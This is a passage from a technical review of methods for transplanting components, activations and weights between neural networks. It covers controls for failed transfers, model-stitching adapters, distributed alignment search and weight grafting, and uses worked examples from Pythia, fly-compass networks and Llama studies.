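Researchers usually compute both measures on general text, so the measures can fail to detect that the recipient lacks a part only one behaviour needs. In the word-counting example, a recipient without a counter could have a high CKA and a low rejection rate on ordinary prose. Good values make a gross mismatch less likely and so raise the prior odds of compatibility somewhat, but they are weak evidence that the recipient has the specific parts the component depends on.

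### What each control excludes

The easiest control after a failure is to return a model's own component to it. The scores should not change, and if they do, the software that reads or writes the component is faulty. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) used this control when it moved the hidden states at one word from trained versions of Show-o2, a model of text and images, into the untrained version. Returning each model's own states reproduced every answer margin exactly. Transplants from the trained versions raised the untrained model's correct answers from 41 to between 47 and 49 out of 56. This control can still miss mistakes that arise only between models, such as pairing the wrong layers.

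A difference in scale is also easy to test. If the donor's activations are much smaller than the recipient's, the recipient's later layers may receive too weak a signal. The researcher can rescale the transplanted vectors to the recipient's usual length and compare their effect with that of random vectors of the same length. If the transplanted vectors do no better than the random ones, their direction made no detectable contribution.

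To check whether the test is too insensitive, a researcher can move a behaviour that is already known to transfer, using the same method, layer and recipient. If this positive control also fails, the original failure is weak evidence. The next best check is whether the method succeeds in a different model. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) copied internal states from the end of one long record into a run on another, and measured the share of the natural difference between the runs that the copy carried over. In Llama-3.1-8B the share was between −0.02 and 0.05, and every interval included zero. In Qwen3.8-27B it was 0.10 to 0.14 when the copy covered four positions, with intervals above zero. The procedure can therefore detect a transfer, though this doesn't prove that it would have detected one in Llama.

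In the Llama transplants, copying four positions erased about half of what the recipient's own record had contributed. The later computation evidently used those positions, but the copied states brought no detectable content from the donor. Checking what a transplant removes can therefore rule out the explanation that the recipient ignored the site altogether.

A researcher can test whether the models' internal axes are mismatched by aligning their coordinates before the transplant, as long as they fit the alignment on text unrelated to the behaviour.

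The remaining control moves other parts of the donor along with the component, usually those that supply its inputs. *LatentPort* (2026) did something similar between language models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Both models combine attention with a recurrent memory, a fixed-size store that the model updates as it reads. The larger model continued a text well when it received an unchanged copy of the smaller model's recurrent memory and a translated version of the smaller model's keys and values. Memory from the wrong donor made the continuation much worse, so the content of the transplant mattered. The experiment did not isolate how much the recurrent memory itself contributed.

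Moving a component together with its companion parts can repair both missing support and mismatched coordinates, so trying alignment alone first helps to tell the two apart. The researcher also has to test the companion parts without the component, as in the four-cell test, because they might produce the behaviour by themselves.

### A translator between two Pythia models

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, ran several of these controls on one failed transfer. They tried to pass a reasoning state from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M while both models read the same multi-hop question, which requires combining several facts from a text. A linear map, the translator, converted the donor's hidden states at layer 8 into the format of the recipient's at layer 16.

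The translator did well on the usual measures. The average cosine similarity between translated and real recipient states was 0.97, and the translator explained 88% of the variation. Zhang and Xin then ran the recipient on 396 questions and counted an answer as correct if the expected word or phrase appeared in the output.

| What the recipient received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (its normal run) | 8.84% |
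| Its own states, returned | 8.84% |
| Text written by the donor, in place of the source text | 8.33% |
| Translated states, added at a strength of 0.01 | 9.26% |
| A partial blend with translated states, at a strength of 0.30 | 4.88% |
| Translated states as replacements | 0.25% |
| Translated states as replacements, rescaled | 0.76% |
| Translated states from another question | 0.59% |
| Random vectors of the recipient's usual length | 0.00% |
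| Zeros | 0.25% |

The second row rules out a general fault in the injection software. Zhang and Xin also confirmed that the two models split every prompt into identical tokens, so the states can't have been injected at the wrong words.

The translated states had an average length of 0.85, while the recipient's own had a length of 68.70, about 80 times as much. This was almost certainly because the translator was trained on recipient states shrunk to a length of 1, so it learned the direction of each state and produced vectors about that long. Stretching them to the right length raised the score only from 0.25% to 0.76%, so the wrong scale was not the only fault.

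The near-normal score after addition doesn't show that the recipient could use the translated states, because at a strength of 0.01, even a vector as long as the recipient's own state would change that state by only 1%. The gain of 0.42 points had a 95% interval of −0.42 to 1.26, but this interval treats three runs on the same 396 questions as 1,188 independent comparisons. If the runs mostly repeat one another, the true interval could be as wide as about −1.0 to 1.9.

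At least four explanations remain:

- The translator's error may be too large or in the wrong directions. After rescaling, an angle of 13 degrees leaves an error of about 16 in a state of length 69. Later layers may depend on exactly the details that the translator lost.
- The recipient's later layers may need information from its own first 16 layers that the smaller model never computes. No translation could supply it.
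- The donor's states may contain no useful reasoning. The smaller model's written notes didn't raise the recipient's score above normal, so it isn't clear that the donor had anything to contribute.
- The recipient may be too weak for the test. It did about as well with the donor's notes as with the source text, possibly because it made little use of either.

Zhang and Xin favour the explanation that the translated states have the wrong direction or distribution, which is reasonable because full replacement did so much damage. They also argue that the identity of the question matters, because states taken from other questions failed. But translated states from the right question scored almost as badly, and with both scores so close to zero, the test can't show a difference between them.

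Another useful control would be to rotate the recipient's own states in random directions by 13 degrees, the size of the translator's error, and put them back. If accuracy collapsed, an error of that size would be enough to explain the failure. If accuracy held up, the problem would have to be the particular directions of the error or information missing from the donor. A task on which the recipient normally scores 70% or 80% would also distinguish a harmful transplant from a useless one much better than a task on which it normally scores below 10%.

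### A compass that fails in its own fly

A component can also fail because the donor works only under very exact conditions. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome*, found this in networks modelled on a circuit that tracks which way a fruit fly is facing. Each network's connections and their relative strengths came from the wiring diagram of one fly's brain. Training then adjusted a gain that scaled the outgoing connections of each neuron or cell type. The task was to remember a heading for 40 steps after the cue had gone.

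The trained networks erred by 0.3 to 1.6 degrees in their own wiring. Yad and Nabila matched the neurons of four flies and moved each network's trained gains and other parameters onto the wiring of each of the other flies, without retraining. The median error for each pair of flies was between 82 and 92 degrees, while guessing would give an error of 90 degrees.

The controls point to a cause other than each fly's circuit needing its own settings. Mapping each network onto its own wiring by the same procedure preserved its performance, so neuron matching was not the problem. The maps also put all neurons of the main compass types in the right compartment in the two flies where labels allowed a check. Overall connection strength explained little, since the best uniform scaling reduced the median error only from 87 to 83 degrees.

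The most informative control compared two reconstructions of the same fly's brain, the second of which kept weak connections that the original had filtered out. The two were 0.022 apart on the authors' scale of wiring differences, whereas different flies were at least 0.108 apart. Networks trained on the original erred by 13 to 74 degrees on the second reconstruction. Making every connection 1% stronger or weaker raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees.

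A simple linear model explains this fragility. Suppose the network stores the heading as a pattern of activity that each step multiplies by some factor. A factor of 1 keeps the pattern indefinitely, while 0.99 leaves 67% of it after 40 steps and 0.98 leaves 45%. Training pushed the real networks very close to a factor of 1, which made them accurate but unable to tolerate small changes. Any two flies differ by far more than 1%, so the transplants would have failed whether or not individual flies need different settings.

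The complete failure also hid a pattern. Yad and Nabila had expected more distant wirings to give worse results, but with nearly every transplant at chance, there was no range left in which to see this. They then trained more robust networks by adding noise, and after each transplant refitted about 30 gains, one per cell type, on the new wiring. Median errors fell as follows:

| Difference between donor and recipient wiring | Before refitting | After refitting |
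|---|---|---|
| Same fly, different filtering of connections | 45° | 8° |
| Same fly, different method of detecting synapses | 83° | 61° |
| Different fly | 88° | 57° |

After refitting, the error did rise with the distance between wirings (rank correlation 0.67). Changing the synapse-detection method within one fly did about as much harm as switching to a different fly. These analyses were exploratory, and the refitting used the heading task itself for training, so some of the recovered accuracy may be new learning. Even so, the result for different filtering shows that a small correction can rescue a transplant that was initially off by 45 degrees.

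The same control would be useful for language models. A researcher could disturb the donor slightly, for example by changing the weights around the component by 1%, and see whether the behaviour remains. If it does not, a failed transfer to a fine-tune or a separately trained model gives little evidence about where the behaviour is located.

### Scores that can hide missing content

A transplant can fail to transfer the donor's content even when the recipient's output stays well formed. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) compressed hidden states into codes and moved these between prompts within Qwen2.5-1.5B and within Llama-3-8B. The prompts belonged to different task families, such as relations between entities, the state of a small program, and logical proofs. Transplants did worse between families than within one family.

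The donor and recipient runs used the same weights here, so the difference can't be due to separately trained networks having different coordinates. The code from one kind of task may have represented something else, or nothing, in the computation for another.

An average over several measures obscures how much content transferred. Ma and colleagues averaged three measures: whether the output matched the donor's target, whether the rest of the recipient's state survived, and whether the transplant avoided copying irrelevant details. For their best type of code, the average was 0.88 within a task family, 0.78 between families and 0.53 for matched random donors. A transplant that did nothing would get full marks on the last two measures and could score 0.67. An average of 0.78 is therefore possible even if only 34% of outputs match the donor's target. To show whether content transferred, researchers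 need to report the match with the donor's target separately.

### How small an effect could the test have found?

Failure to detect a transfer is informative only if the test could have detected a transfer large enough to matter. A test at the usual 5% level has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. If the standard error is 3 percentage points, the smallest effect the test can reliably detect is 8.4 points. When the donor and recipient differ by 60 points, an 8.4-point effect is a recovery score of 0.14, so the test would miss only small transfers. When they differ by 5 points, the test would miss even a perfect transplant about 60% of the time.

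Once the results are in, the upper end of the confidence interval is more useful than knowing that the effect was not significant. In one comparison, *Same Answer, Different Future* found that a transplant closed 0.003 of the gap, with an interval from −0.012 to 0.018, so the transplant is unlikely to have closed more than about 2% of the gap.

A failed transfer is weaker evidence that a component doesn't carry the behaviour if the test often misses real transfers, just as it is if the recipient may be incompatible. If a component has a 50% chance of carrying the behaviour and the recipient has a 90% chance of being compatible, a failure lowers the first probability to 9% when the test never misses a transfer, but only to 35% when it misses half of them.

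These checks can be put in order, with the cheapest first:

1. Measure the behaviour in the donor and the recipient on the same prompts, and calculate the smallest recovery score that the test could reliably detect. If a transfer worth knowing about could be smaller, the failure is inconclusive until there are more data or a larger gap.
2. Remove the component from the donor. If the behaviour survives, the component either plays no part in it or has a backup.
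3. Return each model's own component. Any change in the scores means that there is a fault in the software.
4. Check the recipient's other abilities after the failed transplant. If they have collapsed, match the scale and compare the result with random transplants and with transplants from the wrong input. While the recipient is broken, the missing behaviour is not evidence about the component.
5. Move a behaviour that is known to transfer, through the same layer of the same recipient. If that fails as well, suspect the recipient or the method.
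6. Disturb the donor slightly around the component. If the behaviour disappears, it is too fragile for a transplant to show where it lies.
7. Align the coordinates using text unrelated to the behaviour, and repeat the transplant. A success means that the component was sound and the coordinates did not match.
8. Add the parts of the donor that supply the component's inputs, and test those parts alone too. If the behaviour appears only with both, the component contributes to it but needs inputs that the recipient did not supply in a usable form.
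9. If the transplant still fails, lower the probability that the component carries the behaviour, and report the largest recovery score that the data still allow. The case against the component is strongest when the positive control worked in the same recipient and the alignment was accurate on new text.

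## Does a fitted adapter rescue the test or supply the behaviour itself?

When a direct transplant fails, researchers often train a small adapter to connect the donor's part to the recipient. The translator between the two Pythia models was such an adapter, but it didn't rescue that transfer. When an adapter does make a transfer work, it may only have corrected mismatched coordinates, or it may have learned part of the behaviour during its own training. In the second case, the success is weak evidence about the donor.

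### Two ways to train a stitch

The best-studied adapters come from model stitching. Like the hybrids in the four-cell test, a stitched model runs one network's early layers and then the other's late layers, here the donor's and the recipient's, but it has a trainable map T between them, usually a linear one. Both networks stay frozen while T trains. For an input x, the stitched model computes

late_R(T(early_D(x)))

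Task loss matching adjusts T until this output is correct, so it needs labelled examples of the task. Direct matching ignores the output and the labels. It runs both models on the same inputs and makes the translated donor state as close as possible to the recipient's own state, by minimizing the average of

‖T(early_D(x)) − early_R(x)‖

Fitting a linear adapter is close to ordinary regression. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) used a formula to calculate the adapter from just 100 images.

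### Why task training can create a match

Suppose a donor has learned to tell red from green and nothing else. Its state is (2, 1) for red and (1, 2) for green. The recipient recognizes handwritten digits, and its late layers answer "0" when they receive (1, 0) and "1" when they receive (0, 1). If we label red patches "0" and green patches "1", task training can find the map

T(a, b) = ((2a − b)/3, (2b − a)/3)

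which turns red into (1, 0) and green into (0, 1). The stitched model gets every answer right, although the donor knows nothing about digits. If we swap the labels, training can swap the two outputs of T and do just as well.

This works for more classes too. A linear map can send the donor's average state for each class to any target, as long as no average is a weighted sum of the others. Ten random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always meet this condition. The states within each class also have to be close enough together that the map doesn't mix the classes up. The donor's features don't have to mean the same thing as the recipient's for this to work.

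The word-counting behaviour from earlier has the same weakness. Transformers encode token positions, so an ordinary layer's state at the end of a question differs between short and long questions. An adapter trained on correct word counts might turn that difference into the right digit, even if the transplanted component does no counting.

### Colours, birdsong and noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that this happens in practice. They first used small image classifiers. They trained the recipient to recognize digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so it had to use shape, and they trained the donor only on patches of plain colour. They then trained and tested the stitch on images in which each digit always had its own background colour, and the stitched model did better than the recipient alone.

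Those images still contained digits, so the colour donor might have passed on some shape information. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues took a recipient trained on greyscale digits and trained and tested the stitch on plain colour patches, with each colour standing for one digit. The recipient scored 99.0% on greyscale digits, and the stitched model scored 100% on the patches at every layer they tried.

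Next, they removed the donor. They drew one random vector for each of the ten classes, made 6,000 noisy copies of each, and fed these to the stitch as if they were a donor's states. The stitched model again did at least as well as the recipient.

They then repeated the test with larger networks (ResNet-50). One had been trained on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs altered so that local texture no longer predicts the class and the model has to rely on shape. The table gives the accuracy at three of the six depths.

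| Source of the states | Recipient | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before final classifier | Recipient alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet model | Stylized model | 58.4% | 61.5% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized model | ImageNet model | 10.6% | 17.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet model, ten classes | Birdsong model | 15.4% | 25.0% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered random noise | ImageNet model | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 76.1% |

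The last column comes from a different test in most rows, so the noise is just easier to classify, not a better representation of photographs than the ImageNet model's own. But the usual rule treats a stitch as successful if it reaches the recipient's own accuracy. By that rule, a birdsong recognizer counts as compatible with a model of photographs, and so does noise with an ImageNet model.

In a useful experiment for interpreting transplants, Smith and colleagues used an adapter to stitch a digit classifier to itself, but trained the adapter with every label moved up by one, so that a 7 had to come out as an 8. The adapter could still match the original accuracy, especially in the later layers. The model must represent 7 and 8 differently to tell them apart, so the new pairing can only have come from training the adapter.

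Smith and colleagues think that the success of stitching depends mostly on how well the donor's states separate the classes. When they added more noise around each random vector, accuracy fell. A successful stitch therefore shows that the donor's states distinguish the cases the task needs. It doesn't show that the donor distinguishes them by the features the recipient normally uses, or that the donor carries the behaviour.

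A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because training may not have found a good map. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) joined two large image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, at layer 2. Training the stitch on the task reached only 25.1%, while training it to match the recipient's internal states reached 49.4% or 51.4%, depending on the version. Task training had therefore missed a much better map, probably because the error signal had to travel back through many frozen layers. The remedy was to fit the stitch by matching first and then train it on the task. This helps with failures, but it brings back the risk that the stitch learns the task.

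### What the replies fix

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching. They checked whether each method rates a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer of the same network. Task-trained stitches passed this very easy test for 64% of layers in a ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer, while direct matching always passed. Task training had started from the direct-matching solution, so the training must have caused the failures. They argue that it gives the recipient's late layers states they never normally receive but which happen to produce the right answers.

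Direct matching also found the corresponding layer in a separately trained ResNet more often than task training did (66% of cases, against 35%). In the vision transformers the rates were only 12% and 10%, so the advantage may not carry over to language models.

Direct matching has a further problem for behaviour transfers, because it fits T to reproduce the recipient's own states. If a researcher fits T on prompts where only the donor shows the behaviour, a perfect map would reproduce the recipient's normal state and its normal answer, giving a recovery score of 0. The researcher therefore has to fit T on text where the two models behave alike.

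Direct matching also treats all errors of the same size as equally bad, although the late layers may ignore one and react strongly to another. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, address this by matching the states at the stitch and at every later layer except the output. They minimize a weighted sum of

‖stitched state at layer l − recipient's state at layer l‖ / ‖recipient's state at layer l‖

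and leave out the output to keep task information from leaking into the map.

They tested this on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Even when neither model could resist such images, stitches trained on them with task labels gained some resistance but lost accuracy on normal images. The two kinds of state matching were more stable, and functional latent alignment usually gave the more accurate stitched model. But it still trains the donor's states to imitate the recipient's, so it too needs to be trained on text unrelated to the behaviour.

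In 2026, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* replied directly to Smith and colleagues. It keeps the usual test but also requires that inputs which produce similar states in one model do so in the other. This should expose the colour donor, because two different digits on a red background produce similar states in a model that uses only colour but not in one that uses shape.

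The added requirement is more appropriate for comparing two models than for testing a transplant. A component that carries a new behaviour may have to distinguish inputs that the recipient treats alike, and this mismatch would not count against the component. For example, a donor that gives reckless advice only on medical questions has to represent whether a question is medical, which the recipient may not do.

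### Directions that do more than the whole state

Even a single-direction adapter can inflate the result. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a common way to learn such a direction. It runs the same model on two different inputs and copies only the part of the first run's state that lies along a direction d into the second run. Training adjusts d so that the second run gives the first run's answer.

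Copying one direction often changes the output more than copying the entire state, which is odd because the entire state includes that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why. Let Δ be the difference between the two states and w the sensitivity of the output to each coordinate. For small changes, the effects are

whole state: w · Δ

direction d: (w · d)(d · Δ)

In their example, the states differ only in the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), and the output depends equally on both coordinates, so w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1. The best single direction lies halfway between Δ and w and has an effect of 1.207. It moves the state by (0.854, 0.354), which changes the second coordinate even though the two runs agreed on it. The rest of Δ, which DAS leaves out, would move that coordinate back. If the output depended only on the second coordinate,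 copying the whole state would have no effect, but the halfway direction would still have an effect of 0.5.

DAS finds such directions because it usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer even after the effect exceeds that of copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this across 14 models at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. DAS exceeded that effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where a single direction could clearly do so. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, to a squared error that targets the effect of changing the whole input, the median result was within 3.0% of that target.

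In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with another part of the same layer. Most of those changes were small. Testing on new prompts doesn't reveal that DAS inflates the effect, because the direction it learned inflates the effect on those prompts too.

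These experiments moved states between prompts within a single model, but the algebra also applies when Δ is the difference between a donor and a recipient. If a learned direction gives a recovery score of 0.9 and the whole state gives 0.3 at the same site, the extra 0.6 depends on how training chose the direction and is not evidence that the donor's component is stronger than the whole-state score indicated.

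An innocent explanation for some excesses is that the rest of the donor's state may contain something that suppresses the behaviour, so leaving it out strengthens the behaviour. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested for this with pairs of sentences that differed only in grammatical number, and the excess remained. This explanation is harder to exclude between models because a donor and a recipient usually differ in many ways.

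### Recovery training after a layer transplant

Some researchers retrain the recipient itself after the transplant. In *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (Al-Zuraiqi, 2026), the transplant is three middle layers of a language model. Al-Zuraiqi trains them on a new domain between frozen embeddings and an output layer, inserts them into a full model, and then runs one of two versions of recovery training. The simpler version trains the three layers and one neighbour on each side for another three to five passes through the data. The other version connects the new layers to the old ones with linear maps called bridges. It trains the bridges alone for one pass, then together with the new layers for two more.

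The headline result for GPT-2 is a perplexity of 17.33, compared with 668.40 for LoRA, where lower is better. But another comparison with the same model and 1,000 training texts gave very different numbers:

| Method | Uses donor layers | Parameters trained | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct replacement | Yes | 28.5% | 27.99 |
| Bridges | Yes | 18.0% | 38.68 |
| LoRA | No | 0.24% | 38.51 |
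| Full fine-tuning | No | 100% | 35.50 |

LoRA's perplexity is 17 times lower here than in the headline comparison, so most of the headline advantage probably comes from how the baselines were trained or tested. With bridges, the transplant did no better than LoRA without a transplant. Direct replacement beat full fine-tuning, but its donor layers had trained for five passes before recovery began, and that extra training may explain the difference.

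Some of the other scores are hard to believe. After recovery training, two larger models reached a best perplexity of 1.00, which would mean they predicted almost every test token with near certainty. It seems more likely that the training and test text overlapped or that the scoring contained an error.

Al-Zuraiqi's baselines omit the most informative comparison, which would give the recipient's original layers and their neighbours the same recovery training. Without it, we can't tell how much of the behaviour came from the donor layers and how much the recipient learned during that training.

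### Controls for a fitted map

It is safest to fit the adapter on text unrelated to the behaviour. If the donor is a fine-tuned model, it is even better to fit the adapter between the donor's base model and the recipient, since neither shows the behaviour. If the transfer then succeeds, it is hard to attribute the success to the adapter. A failure is still inconclusive, because activations on unrelated text may vary little along the directions that the behaviour depends on, which would make the adapter inaccurate along them.

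Limiting the map's capacity also helps, but less than one might expect. The stitches of Smith and colleagues were already simple linear maps, and DAS learns only one direction. A pure rotation is stricter because it can't amplify a weak signal, but it can still swap two clusters of states, which relabels them.

If the researcher has to train the map on the task, they should also fit a second map to a donor without the behaviour, such as the original donor's base model, using the same examples and amount of training. Suppose the recovery score is 0.8 with the original donor and 0.7 with the base model. The adapter and the recipient can then produce most of the behaviour from the base model's states, and the donor's further training adds little. If the score with the base model is only 0.1, that training clearly matters, although it may only have made the cases easier to separate. Shuffling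 the labels, as in the experiment with the digit classifier, shows how easily the same map can learn an arbitrary pairing.

If the recipient's own layers train after the transplant, the matching control is a copy of the recipient that gets the same recovery training with no donor part. Al-Zuraiqi's study lacks this control. A second copy should get the same recovery training plus the extra passes that the donor layers had before the transplant, to separate the effect of what those layers learned from the effect of longer training. If the second copy does as well as the transplanted model, ordinary training could have supplied whatever the transplant added.

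## Do transplanted weights and transplanted activations answer the same question?

Even without a trained adapter, a transplant can bring in more than the component itself. An activation patch brings in the result of everything the donor computed up to that point, whereas grafted weights act on input computed by the recipient. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same component even when neither is faulty.

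Suppose that in the word-counting donor, a neuron counts the words in the question, an attention head carries the count to the last token, and later layers print it. Fine-tuning changed only the neuron. The recipient has the same head and the same later layers, but its neuron always outputs 0. For a question of seven words, the count that reaches the recipient's last token is:

| Component moved | Activation patch | Weight graft |
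|---|---|---|
| Neuron that counts | 7 | 7 |
| Head that carries the count | 7 | 0 |

Patching the head's output from the donor into the recipient transfers the behaviour because that output carries a word count already computed by a neuron in the donor. The recipient's head already has the same weights as the donor's, so grafting them changes nothing. A researcher who used only activation patches might wrongly conclude that the head computes the count.

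To see how the two effects relate, let f(w, h) be the output of a component with weights w and input h. With D for the donor and R for the recipient, an activation patch changes the component's output by

f(w_D, h_D) − f(w_R, h_R) = [f(w_D, h_R) − f(w_R, h_R)] + [f(w_D, h_D) − f(w_D, h_R)]

The first bracket is the effect of the weight graft, and the second is what the donor's earlier layers add. Suppose the component multiplies its input by its weight. The recipient has a weight of 1 and an input of 2, and the donor has a weight of 3 and an input of 5. The recipient's output is 2, the graft raises it to 6, and the patch raises it to 15. The graft accounts for only 4 of the 13 that the patch adds.

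If a weight graft has no effect, the component may only relay a signal, or fine-tuning may have changed it to read an input that the recipient doesn't produce. Putting the recipient's component into the donor distinguishes these cases, as long as the donor has no backup for that component. The donor keeps the behaviour if fine-tuning didn't change the relay, and loses it if the behaviour depends on the component's new weights.

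### Choosing weights token by token

Activation patches often replace the whole residual stream at a token. The stream is a running total, so this also deletes whatever the recipient had computed there. Nief and colleagues designed dynamic weight grafting to avoid the problem. The model reads the prompt one token at a time, and before each token the researcher chooses which components will use fine-tuned weights:

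weights of component c at token t = fine-tuned if γ_c(t) = 1, base if γ_c(t) = 0

The model processes the token, stores its keys and values, and returns to the base weights. Later tokens read the stored keys and values as usual. The grafted component works on whatever the residual stream contains at that point, so it overwrites nothing.

In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, the same group (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on newly learned facts. They fine-tuned four language models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters on 1,000 invented films with real actors. Each film appeared in about ten short texts. The test prompts looked like "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and an answer counted as correct if the start of the co-star's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

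| Tokens that use the fine-tuned weights | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Nearly as many as the fine-tune, in all four models |
| All tokens except those | Almost none, in all four models |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma, where the fine-tune reached 100% |
| First actor's name only | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| All tokens except the last | Almost none in Gemma, Llama 3 and Pythia, many more in GPT-2 XL |

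The fine-tuned weights seem to work in two ways. While the model processes the actor's name, they add information about the co-star to the residual stream, which the paper calls enrichment. At the last token, they retrieve the co-star, which the paper calls recall.

The actor's name comes first in this prompt, so the base model has processed essentially nothing before it. Grafting in all the fine-tuned weights at the name's tokens therefore produces the keys and values that the fine-tuned model would have stored, which makes it the same intervention as patching in those activations. The two interventions are very different at the last token, where patching in the fine-tuned model's final state would supply the finished answer, while the grafted weights have to retrieve the co-star from what the base model stored about the name. In Gemma, the grafted weights retrieved the co-star for about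 half of the films.

### How redundant are the two routes?

In Gemma, the two routes mostly don't serve as backups for each other, although one alone is sometimes enough. With fine-tuned weights at every token except the last, the model got almost nothing right, so enrichment was rarely enough without recall. Fine-tuned weights at the last token alone were enough for 53% of the films, so most of the others must have needed both routes.

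The words between the name and the last token also matter. In every model except Gemma, grafting everything but the name worked better than grafting only the last token, and the difference was large in Pythia and GPT-2 XL. But grafting only those middle words achieved almost nothing. They contribute only when other fine-tuned weights are present, which is the pattern expected from distributed support.

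How well each route works alone also depends on training. Both became weaker when the learning rate was ten times lower and ordinary text was mixed into the training data. The 53% overstates how often the grafted model would name the co-star, because a prediction counts as correct if the right name is anywhere in the top five. Among five randomly chosen Gemma predictions with only the last token grafted, the right name was in the top five four times but came first only once. In one of those four, the right token had a probability of 0.8%, while "John" had 90.1%.

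Nief and colleagues then looked for the parts of the last-token route that hold the facts. They needed a recipient that had learned the format of the task but not the answers, so they used the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A starred with B" usually can't answer the same question about B. They trained one model on each pair of actors in one order only, and another on both orders. Both models learned the task, but only the second learned the facts being tested.

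Grafting only the attention output matrix and the MLPs from the second model into the first at the last token worked almost as well as grafting the complete layers. Leaving out the output matrix reduced accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3. When the recipient was the original base model, however, the graft also needed attention weights trained on the task, both at the actor's name and at the last token. The first model didn't need these additional weights, as it had already learned the task. An activation patch at the end of the route would have carried over the effects of the additional attention weights without showing that they were necessary.

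### Weight Patching and its anchor direction

Weight Patching, the method of Sun and colleagues, compares the two kinds of transplant on the same components. The behaviour is obedience to simple instructions, such as writing only in capital letters or using no commas, in Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. A whole answer is hard to score after each of thousands of transplants, so they use an internal direction as a substitute. They run the fine-tune on prompts with and without the instruction and calculate

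v = average of (state with the instruction − state without it)

at one token and one layer. They choose the layer at which adding v to the base model restores the most obedience. This v is the anchor direction, and the anchor score F is the similarity between a model's state at that place and v. The restoration score of a component c is then

E(c) = average of [F(base with c from the fine-tune) − F(base)] / [F(fine-tune) − F(base)]

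This is the recovery score with the anchor score in place of the behaviour. "With c" can mean with the component's weights or with its activations, and the prompt is the same in both cases.

On the capital-letters task, activation patches pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight grafts pointed mainly to neurons in the early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly hurt performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Removing the early neurons also hurt performance, and restoring them recovered much more. For components after the anchor layer, Sun and colleagues measured how close the next-token probabilities came to those of the fine-tuned model, and neurons again had the largest effects.

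Sun and colleagues conclude that the model follows an instruction in stages. Early neurons carry what fine-tuning added, heads in the middle layers gather it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into output. This fits the toy example, in which the neuron counts and the head relays the count. But the early neurons work only as a group. Performance collapsed when a fairly small set of them was removed, but no single neuron accounted for the behaviour.

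Part of the contrast between heads and neurons may come from which weights are grafted. For a neuron, Sun and colleagues move all of its weights. For a head, they move only the query and output weights, because in most of these models several heads share their key and value weights. If fine-tuning changed a head mainly through its keys and values, the graft would not transfer that change, and the head would look like a relay.

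They also traced the signal backwards from the 20 most important heads to the 200 neurons that seemed to supply each one. On average, 34% to 37% of these neurons, depending on the model, were also among those the weight method ranked highest. That is far above chance, but some overlap was to be expected because both lists depend on the same weight differences and anchor score.

Exact tests of single neurons are also slow, taking about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for the 13B model. Sun and colleagues therefore screen neurons with an approximation that multiplies each weight's change by the gradient of the anchor score with respect to that weight. It takes seconds, but it found only 80% of the exact method's top 1,000 neurons in the 3B model and 49% in the 13B model.

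### Does restoring the direction restore the behaviour?

A transplant can raise the anchor score without adding anything along the anchor direction. If the score is a cosine similarity, a state of (3, 4) scores 0.6 against an anchor direction of (1, 0). Changing the state to (3, 0) raises the score to 1, although the component along the anchor direction is still 3. The score also describes one token at one layer, while the model has to follow the instruction throughout its answer.

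Sun and colleagues did check behaviour directly. They put the top 5% of heads and neurons from the fine-tune into the base model, let it write complete answers, and used a program to test whether the answers followed the instructions. The transplant recovered a substantial part of the fine-tune's performance, and components chosen by weight grafts did better than those chosen by activation patches. In the 3B model, 5% is about 34 heads and 11,500 neurons, so the result is good evidence for the ranking as a whole but weak evidence about any one component.

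The study also covers only six of the benchmark's tasks, because the directions for the others were too weak to analyse reliably. So even when the fine-tuned model follows an instruction, a single direction may not capture how it does so.

An experiment on month arithmetic separates internal structure from behaviour more sharply. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,074 questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months. The base model got 36.3% right. It was always correct when the answer fell in the same year, but did badly on longer offsets.

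Earlier research had found that the model represents numbers as points on circles. On a circle with period T, the number v lies at

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T))

so with a period of 10, the numbers 3 and 13 share a point. The base model's points are only roughly in place. Todd and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter on the correct answers, which raised accuracy to 71.9%. They trained another adapter without any answers, only to move the points at layer 18 closer to their ideal positions, and accuracy rose to 73.3%. Both adapters made the circles more exact.

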